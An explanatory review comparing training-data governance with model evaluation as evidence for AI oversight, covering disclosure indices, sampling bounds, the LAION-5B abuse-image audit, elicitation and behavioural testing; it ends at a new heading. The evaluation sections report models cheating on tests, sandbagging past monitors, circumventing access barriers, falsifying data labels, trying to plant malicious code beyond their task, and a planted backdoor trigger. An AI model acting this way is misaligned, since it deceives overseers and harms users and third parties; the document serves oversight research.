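# Data governance and model evaluation in AI oversight: what each can verify and how they combine

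## Two kinds of evidence about an AI system

Regulators, outside auditors and a developer's own employees can draw on two main sources of evidence when they oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system. One is the training data and the records kept about them. Data governance means the rules and practices for collecting, filtering, documenting, sharing and securing these data. The other source is model evaluation, which means testing a trained model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Some writers on AI policy hold that the two complement each other, so an overseer needs both. Whether they are right depends on what each can establish, which in turn depends on how developers build models and what data and records they keep.

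### What development leaves behind

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The developer (the organisation that trains the model) feeds in examples, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out.

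Developers and data workers first gather a very large number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. An overseer can hope to find the dataset from this stage and its provenance, which is the record of where the data came from and what people did to it. A good provenance record names the sources and the contractors and states the rules by which a filter kept or dropped a document. Part of this record is held outside the developer, so a developer can have a dataset without its full provenance. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) traces a supply chain that starts with the people who write posts and papers and passes through aggregators such as Common Crawl, which collects web pages, and vendors such as Scale AI.

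Pre-training is the first, large-scale stage of training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model along with technical records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what an investigator might collect after an AI system has caused harm. The items from pre-training are the weights, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the run), the training configuration and the training logs.

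Fine-tuning adapts the base model to its intended use by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. Developers show the model worked examples, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, as with mathematics and code. The size of a fine-tuning dataset is a poor guide to its importance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specifications. Their internal test reports are therefore part of the development record, and the model that reaches an outside tester has usually been adjusted repeatedly in response to earlier tests.

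The developer then combines the model with other software to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The overseer's list now also includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer to the model), the safety filters and the tools the model may use. At release, the developer either publishes the weights for download or keeps them and offers access through an interface. Use of the system then generates logs. The developer also updates the system, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use.

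Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence closest to an incident, such as the model's internal state while it produced a harmful output, vanishes almost at once, while the lasting evidence may be the hardest to reach. Outsiders see little of either for most leading models. The international report finds limited public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test the most advanced models, particularly those that companies use only internally. It accepts that some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

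### Data governance, evaluation and audit

People use the phrase "data governance" for two aims. The older aim is to protect the people whose data a developer uses from harms such as privacy breaches, copyright infringement and discrimination. The newer aim is to control what models learn. Hausenloy and colleagues call this "frontier data governance", by which they mean monitoring and controlling data at every stage of development to reduce the risks of advanced models, above all the risk that a model acquires specific dangerous abilities.

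Keeping training data lawful and keeping dangerous information out of it are different aims. A collection of published virology papers might raise no legal difficulty but still contain information that overseers don't want in a model, while a library of pirated novels may break the law without adding anything dangerous. The tools overlap more than the aims do, since a developer can use the same kind of filter to remove private records or weapon-making instructions.

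An audit is broader than a model evaluation because it examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or criteria, and the auditor may use tests, data, documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two activities within an audit. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation. Verification establishes whether a particular statement is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. The paper argues that model tests alone cannot support every claim about safety, because risk also arises from hardware and company decisions, and because a model can do harm without being released to the public.

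### What an examiner can reach

How much an auditor can establish depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the examiner can reach | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Sets of test questions; attempts to provoke failures by hand or by automated search |
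| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Searches for failures that use this information as a guide |
| White-box | Weights and internal computations, with the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks; study of what the model represents internally; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Examination of the data and methods; tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

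White-box access to a model's weights does not include outside-the-box access to its training data and documents. An auditor who has all the weights needs a copy of the training data, or a way to query it, before examining it, and one who has only the data and documents cannot query the model. Usage of the terms varies, which could matter in a contract. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the training data as part of white-box access.

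Disclosure about data also comes in degrees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that a developer could at a minimum name the topics and websites it excluded. A fuller disclosure would give the proportion of dual-use material (useful for harm as well as for legitimate work) and an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. The fullest would break down the dataset in numbers and let evaluators run controlled queries on it. Practice fell far short of this in January 2026, when they wrote. Outside evaluators often had only black-box access, limited and frequently unverifiable information, and days rather than weeks to work. For Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluators had about a week.

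### A health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used both kinds of evidence to study a system far simpler than a chatbot. American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which gave extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this class scored about 200 million people a year. The paper examined one widely used tool, using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

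The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores, and training objective, as well as data on what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get all of this. The inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, without race. The label, which is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict, was total medical spending in the following year.

To test for bias, they compared the two groups at equal scores. For a score R and an outcome Y, the algorithm is unbiased in this sense if

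E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

or in words, if Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. Everything turns on what one puts in for Y. With cost, the algorithm passed. At the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A tester who checked the algorithm against its own label would have found little to report.

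The algorithm failed when it was judged on illness instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients enrolled automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

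The gap comes from the choice of label. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The researchers attribute this to unequal access to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate Black patients' need. The researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by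 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

This case gives only qualified support for using both sources. The label alone gave grounds for suspicion but no measure of the harm, since cost and health correlate strongly. Testing the model against patients' illness measured the harm but did not establish its cause. Without the training data and the objective, the researchers write, outsiders can only guess at the mechanism. The test would have exposed the fault by itself, but the development record made it possible to diagnose and repair it. The test also depended on data about patients' actual health, which came from hospital records rather than from the model or its documentation.

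Later work suggests that examining the data could have revealed more than it did. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a data-based measure called AEquity. Its developers report that it could identify the least biased of the three labels using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But their method, too, needed health measures alongside the costs.

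### What an overseer may ask

The health-care case turned on one narrow question about one number. An overseer of a present-day general-purpose model may want answers to at least these:

1. Did the developer have a lawful right to use the data?
2. What do the data contain?
3. What can the model do?
4. How will it behave in use?
5. Are the developer's statements about all of this true?

Lawfulness depends on the permissions people have given one another, which cannot be read from a model's outputs. The contents of a dataset can be inspected, at least in principle. Ability and behaviour need separate questions because a model that can help with a crime may refuse to, and a model that refuses during testing may comply later. Whether the developer's statements are true bears on the other four questions. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced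 models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement is useful, but it also needs to be verified. There is no settled method for answering any of the five questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists identifying problematic data, verifying training data and reliably evaluating models as separate unsolved problems.

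The two sources of evidence are complementary, as Hausenloy and colleagues argue for advanced models. Each can help answer questions that the other leaves open. Where both bear on the same question, each can reveal some of the errors that the other misses.

This would be wrong if either testing or reading the data could settle every question that matters, because the other would then add only expense and delay. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, partly support relying mainly on testing. They make black-box access the minimum for any audit because an auditor can definitively attribute its results to the system itself, while other evidence is less conclusive, and they think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary. They also concede that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. Google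 went further in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

The claim would also be false if both sources went wrong on the same cases, because a second examination would then add no protection. The health-care algorithm was nearly such a case. A reviewer of its data would have approved it after seeing that race was absent from the inputs and that cost was the customary label in the industry. A tester would also have approved it, probably after measuring how well it predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one.

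## What inspecting training data and its records can establish

Overseers of a general-purpose model usually start with much less than the researchers who examined the hospital software. Often they have a page or two that the developer wrote about its own data. How much they can check depends on the form of the record. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documents about the data from access to the data itself, and most developers offer outsiders only documents.

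### From public summaries to the dataset

The least detailed record is the public summary, which the European Union and California now both require. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI's summary for California is short and touches on each of the law's twelve categories, while Anthropic's has more structure. OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data (data generated by AI models), and human-labelled and user data. A reader can learn from this that user data go into training, but not whether a particular book was used. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the first disclosures "broad and vague" at best.

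Some developers disclose more. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for the training-content summaries required by European law for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They found five, which they graded on a 242-item checklist. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although enforcement did not begin until August. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which the company had not labelled as a summary under the law, scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

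These grades measure how well a developer filled in a form. Bria AI scored 87% for transparency with a summary that declares only licensed data. That declaration leaves little else to disclose, but readers still have to trust that it is true.

A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives more detail. The makers of a dataset answer a standard set of questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. A data card presents similar facts in a shorter, structured form. Either can help a reader judge whether a dataset suits a purpose, for example whether a set of medical records covers the patients a hospital treats.

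Orr objects that people usually write such documents after the dataset is built. Building a dataset involves a lot of improvisation, but the write-up presents it as a clean sequence of steps, which hides decisions that someone might have contested. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers choose which pages to collect. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of institutions. A datasheet could accurately give the source as "the public web" without disclosing how the crawler chose pages or which sites it favoured.

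A provenance log avoids part of the problem if staff record the date and licence of each batch of data as they work. An examiner can then trace a document back to its supplier, or find every file from a vendor who turns out to have sold pirated books. Shen and colleagues add consent, contracts, and data labellers' pay to the list of things to record. Questioning the model cannot recover these facts, and reading the text would rarely reveal them. But these checks require a log, and the law firm Perkins Coie warns that developers may need a lot of time to compile information about older training data, especially if they did not retain or document the data well.

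Access to the data comes in three forms. With a membership query, the examiner submits a document and learns whether it is in the dataset. Subset access provides part of the data, or the instructions that generated them. Full access provides everything. Shen and colleagues match the questions people ask about training data to the least disclosure that could answer them:

| Question | Least disclosure needed | Can an outsider confirm the answer? |
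|---|---|---|
| Do the data include personal information? | Written description | Regulators may need the dataset, or complaints from people whose details a model reveals |
| Is this person's information, or this author's book, in the data? | Membership query | Only with access to the data behind the answer |
| Did the developer license what it used? | Supply-chain record | With difficulty; regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
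| Did the people who labelled the data receive fair pay? | Supply-chain record | Not at present |
| Do the data represent the people the system will serve? | A large random sample, or the whole dataset | Yes, if the data are the ones used |

As of January 2026, no law required developers to answer membership queries, which are questions about whether a specific item was in the training data. Authors and private individuals therefore cannot use the summaries that the law does require to find out what they most often want to know, which is whether their own work or personal data was included.

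### How much developers disclose

Companies disclose less about their data than about almost anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Five indicators cover the training data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to the data, and whether outsiders could replicate them. Companies earned 15% of these five points on average, and eight companies earned none. They averaged 31% on the indicators about how they acquired the data, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. This gap also weakens the evidence from model evaluations, because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data.

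Individual companies' scores vary widely around the averages. IBM earned all 34 points available for the resources that go into a model, including data, computing power and code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned three at most, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's own choice. This seems right but incomplete, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses and may face different pressures than a company with a popular chatbot does.

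According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers replaced or revised all but nine indicators and made several stricter. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%.

The index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable models whose weights anyone can download. None came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Publishing everything is possible, however. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

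### Searching a corpus too large to read

Even with full access to a corpus of one billion documents, an examiner reading one document per minute would need more than 8,000 working years to finish. Examiners therefore depend on automated searches.

The simplest method is a keyword search. It takes few resources and is easy to explain, but it misses misspellings, euphemisms and languages the examiner forgot to include, and it flags virology textbooks as well as weapon recipes. A search index, built in one pass through the corpus, speeds up the work by recording where each word or phrase occurs, so each query takes moments. Membership queries can also use this index. Shen and colleagues note that these queries work best for long, distinctive passages, because short ones appear in many unrelated documents. An exact search can miss paraphrases and translations.

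Examiners use hash matching to find known items in a corpus. A hash function turns each file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint, which the examiner compares with a list of fingerprints of prohibited files. This can be done without viewing the files or holding copies of the prohibited ones. With an exact hash, changing one pixel produces a different fingerprint, so for images examiners also use perceptual hashes, which tolerate resizing and small edits. Neither kind can find material that is not yet on a list.

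A classifier is a small model, trained on labelled examples, that scores each document for the likelihood that it belongs to some category, such as instructions for making explosives. Because harmful documents are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless documents than harmful ones. If a classifier catches 99% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then in a corpus of a billion documents, 250 of them harmful, it will flag about 248 harmful documents and 10 million harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read some 40,000 flagged documents for each harmful one. Cutting the false alarms to one in 10,000 still leaves about 100,000 harmless documents to review. Developers can accept a 1% false alarm rate when they filter, since they lose little by discarding 1% of a corpus. But an examiner who wants to establish what a corpus contains would spend most of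 the effort on false alarms.

Reuel and colleagues list the infrastructure for analysing large datasets as a separate open problem. All these searches are also limited because the examiner has to decide beforehand what to look for.

### What a random sample can rule out

Random sampling needs no such decision. The examiner picks documents at random, then reads and judges each one. The examiner can also use the sample to estimate how much they may have missed.

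Let f be the share of documents in the corpus that are bad. One random draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Now suppose the examiner reads n documents and finds nothing. The largest f that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which an empty sample would have a 5% chance:

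(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An examiner who checks 3,000 documents and finds none bad can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 documents in the dataset is bad.

That is enough for many purposes. If the worry is that 5% of a corpus consists of private medical records, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include some. The method fails when a tiny number of documents matters, and it sometimes does: in 2025 Anthropic and its research partners planted a hidden trigger in language models with about 250 documents. In a corpus of one billion, 250 documents are a share of 0.00000025. A random sample of one million has an expected 0.25 of them in it, and the chance that it includes any is

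1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

At a minute each, an examiner would need about eight working years to read a million documents, and would still miss all 250 bad documents nearly four times in five. A clean result would show only that the corpus probably holds fewer than 3,000 bad documents, and 3,000 is twelve times the number that matters here. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the examiner would need to read a sample of about 12 million, which would take 100 working years.

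Two assumptions make even these figures optimistic. The formula assumes that the reader recognises every bad document on sight. If readers recognise only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and someone who plants a document has a strong reason to make it look ordinary. The draws must also be random and under the examiner's control, because a sample that the developer picks supports no bound.

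Provenance records can greatly reduce the number of documents an examiner needs to sample. Suppose the log shows that 10 million of the documents came from one website that anyone can edit, and the examiner has reason to think that any planted documents are there. The 250 planted documents would then make up one in 40,000 of that portion, and a sample of about 120,000 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. That sample is a hundredth of the size needed when searching the whole dataset, but the reduction depends on both the log and the examiner's suspicion being right.

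### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, inspected the training dataset LAION-5B and reported finding child sexual abuse images in it. The non-profit LAION had published the dataset, an index of some 5.8 billion images from across the internet with their captions. Developers had used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

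David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, wrote the report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023); CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. The team found the images by hash matching and checked only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports at least 1,008 images. The true number was probably higher, because the check was partial and hash matching finds only images already catalogued.

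Random sampling would probably have missed these images. If the 1,008 images had been the only ones, a sample of one million would have had about a 16% chance of including any. Hash matching succeeded because other people had already identified the images and listed their fingerprints. No comparable list exists for a newly written document planted in a text corpus.

Testing the image generators would not have shown whether they were trained on real abuse images either. The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, had already reported that people could use openly available generators to make realistic child abuse imagery. But a generator can combine things it learned from separate pictures, so it could have produced the same outputs without any abuse images in its dataset. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains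 that the new investigation showed developers had trained the models on real abuse images. Training on real images matters to the children in them, some of whom appear many times.

Fortune (2023) reported that LAION took its datasets down and said it would make sure they were safe before republishing them. Thiel blamed a competitive field in which developers had "effectively rushed" many projects to market. Withdrawing the dataset could not change models already trained on it. The Stanford group thought the images were likely to influence those models' abilities, but counting the images in a dataset cannot show by how much.

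The audit was possible because LAION had published its index. A company that keeps its dataset private can run the same check, but outsiders can't repeat it.

### What a clean dataset leaves open

When an examiner finds nothing wrong, that finding covers only the data provided, and part of the training data may be missing. Shen and colleagues distinguish between confirming that the developer used the data it disclosed and confirming that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder. An examiner who suspects that a particular book is missing from the record can look for traces of it in the model, but one with no particular suspicion doesn't know what to look for.

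Developers also have a motive to leave things out. Copyright holders have sued several of them, and a complete record of the training data would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. Shen and colleagues think a developer might reasonably prefer the penalty for a poor disclosure to the liability a full one could bring.

They compare this with the labels on American food. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI disclosures are, if anything, harder to check than food labels, because an inspector can buy a box of cereal and measure its vitamins, but nobody can recover a full list of training data from a finished model.

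The data an examiner receives may also differ from the data used in training. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a dataset at almost no cost and store it on ordinary drives, while large-scale computing needs buildings full of specialised hardware. A developer could therefore show the examiner a filtered copy and train on the original. Staff could also hand over the wrong version by mistake, since a corpus goes through many rounds of filtering and mixing, and the files would look the same to the examiner in either case.

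Even a complete and genuine dataset does not determine how a model behaves, because a developer can give some examples more weight than others during training. Shen and colleagues therefore hold that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. In their reading, no transparency rule covers weighting built into the training algorithm. Hausenloy and colleagues, who favour controls on data, accept that some abilities may not trace back to particular examples. They also note that a model may need to see racist text to recognise it. Finding such text in a corpus is therefore a reason to test the model, but it does not show that the model is racist.

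### Synthetic data

Developers generate a growing share of their training data themselves, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the data come from outside. Hausenloy and colleagues cite estimates that developers could run out of suitable public text between 2026 and 2032, and training on model-generated data is one way to continue. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards its successes. The model produces much of its own training material during the run, so there is no finished corpus to inspect beforehand.

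Provenance records work because data change hands, which leaves evidence with other parties that can contradict a false account. Examples include a crawler's visit to a website, a vendor's invoice and a publisher's signed licence. A developer that generates data on its own computers leaves no such evidence with others. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a developer could therefore generate data covertly. They add that its unreleased model may not yet have the public version's safeguards, so it could write dangerous training material that the public version would refuse to write. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, list three further dangers: help for malicious actors, biases that arise spontaneously, and gradual drift in a model's values.

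A useful record of synthetic data would list the model that generated it, the model's version, the prompts, and the rules for keeping or discarding the results. An examiner might then ask the same questions about that model's training data, and trace any synthetic data there back in the same way. Current practice falls well short of this. Even Hugging Face, which scored 83% overall for the transparency of its SmolLM3 summary, got only 60% on the section that covers synthetic data, and zero for usefulness. It left out the field for generating models that are on the market and put the information under models that are not. Blankvoort and colleagues treat this as an easily corrected slip. It also shows how new this kind of record-keeping is, since Hugging Face was among the more open developers they assessed.

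### Secrecy, privacy and controlled access

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI made this argument in court against California's disclosure law, and also claimed that the law compels speech. A federal court denied its challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. The objection is weak against publishing a general summary, since IBM discloses far more and remains in business. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) notes that small teams have managed disclosure too. The objection is much stronger against publishing a whole dataset, because a competitor could quickly copy the results of years of collecting and filtering.

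The other objection is privacy, because a large web corpus contains names, addresses and medical details, and each new reader intrudes further on the people concerned. The developer could remove these details before the examiner sees the data, but then the examiner could not check how much personal information the model was trained on.

Both objections are strongest against publishing the data, which an examiner does not need. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers above a certain threshold disclose their datasets to a third-party evaluator. The examiner could work under supervision on the developer's machines in a secure room, taking away only notes that both sides have cleared. The examiner could also use remote queries, sending a search or a small program that the developer runs where the data are stored. Only the result comes back, such as a count of matching documents. The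 examiner never holds the corpus, and few people, if any, have to read the private records in it.

Controlled access can still leak private information through counts. If one query counts the records of patients with a certain illness in a town, and the next counts the same records without one named person, the difference reveals whether that person has the illness. Developers can limit the number of queries or add small random errors to the answers, but both measures make it harder to find rare documents, which may be the ones that matter. Reuel and colleagues list privacy-preserving access for third parties among the problems that still need technical work.

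Remote queries also give the developer more control over the evidence, because its own machines produce the answers. Shen and colleagues note that checking the answer to a membership query requires access to the data itself. A secure room gives the developer less control, because the examiner can open files and draw random samples, although the developer still chooses which files are in the room. Under either arrangement, the developer may still fear lawsuits. Confidentiality keeps a dataset from competitors, but a developer that trained on pirated books may worry more about what the examiner will tell a regulator or a court.

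## What testing a model can establish

Testers don't need the developer's dataset, so they avoid most disputes over trade secrets and private records. Anyone who can query a model can test it, and for a released model that may require only a paid account. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, while behavioural tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it attacks a network without being asked.

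### A capability evaluation, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, regularly measures how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The question "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad to test, so testers narrow it to something like "Can this model, working alone, take over this simulated network?"

Next, evaluators choose tasks to represent the danger. AISI uses short challenges, in which the model must exploit a flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, and longer simulations called cyber ranges, in which it must complete a chain of steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one range, The Last Ones.

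Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They write instructions, choose tools, and connect the model to them with software called a harness. They also set a budget, often counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With a larger budget, a model can reason for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes.

Scoring is simple when the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Outputs vary from run to run, so testers repeat tasks and report a success rate. AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing.

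Finally, the testers use the score to infer something about the model. The strength of that inference depends on whether the model succeeded or failed.

### Why failure proves less than success

A model that takes over the simulated network has shown that it can. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too small a budget. Let score(s) be a model's average score under test setup s, and define its ability as the best score that any setup could produce:

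ability = max over all s of score(s)

If a model's ability is the best score it can reach under any setup, then any measured score is a lower bound on that ability. Nobody can try every setup, so testing alone does not give a matching upper bound.

A test with a small token budget can greatly understate what a model can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model. For the most advanced models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimated time horizon on the short challenges from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster. AISI found that the tokens a task requires grow with the time a person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off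 the longest tasks first. An overseer worried about serious attacks probably cares most about those tasks.

More computing power does not always improve a model's score. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of scores against compute, because a curve that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit than a single low score. The paper also warns that a flat curve may reflect the test's rules rather than the model.

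Success can mislead too, though less often. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the hidden text through a mistake in the test has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one the test was meant to measure. Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded before they count the success.

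A model may also fail a test because it underperformed on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Concluding from behaviour alone that a model cannot do something therefore requires assuming that it cooperated with the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes experiments in which OpenAI told the model to underperform and its monitors failed to detect it. This weakens any assurance that rests on a low score, although it doesn't show that the model underperforms without such an instruction.

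### How a changed setup moved a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, and the score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with a person. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this result to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. At each move the model had its past actions and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI reran the games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth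 as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar gap. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The better result cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At the "low" reasoning setting, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

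ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. Scores from the standard harness compare companies' models under identical, minimal conditions, while the other scores show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For an overseer concerned about misuse, the higher score is usually the relevant one, since customers can use those features too. A developer may prefer to advertise the high score for puzzles and the low one for cyberattacks, so it matters that reports state the setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about ability that omits the elicitation conditions is only a claim about one test configuration.

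### What behavioural tests add

To measure what a model tends to do, testers put it in a situation where it could misbehave and record what happens. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model is doing office work when it meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Nobody could have worked out those rates from the training data. Because both models faced the same situations, the comparison between them is also fairly strong, even if neither rate holds in ordinary use.

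Rare behaviour is hard to catch by testing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs, or 0.17%. A tester who made only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. More runs put a tighter bound on how often a behaviour occurs, just as sampling more documents does for a dataset's contents, but the bound applies only to the situations tested. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase, even a million runs without that phrase will not reveal the misbehaviour.

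Small changes to a test can also greatly change how a model behaves. AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, the model went beyond its assignment and tried to slip malicious code into software that other people use. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. In a related OpenAI test, the model could cheat by attacking equipment outside its task, but it never did. OpenAI warns that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere, and AISI's result supports the warning.

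The same difficulty arises with much simpler systems. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence from one kind of change does not cover others. For example, an image classifier that stays accurate under random noise still needs a separate test in fog. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because their uses vary so much. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give the example of teachers who plan lessons with the same model that programmers use to write software. An average over all uses could hide a failure in one of them.

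### Models that recognise a test

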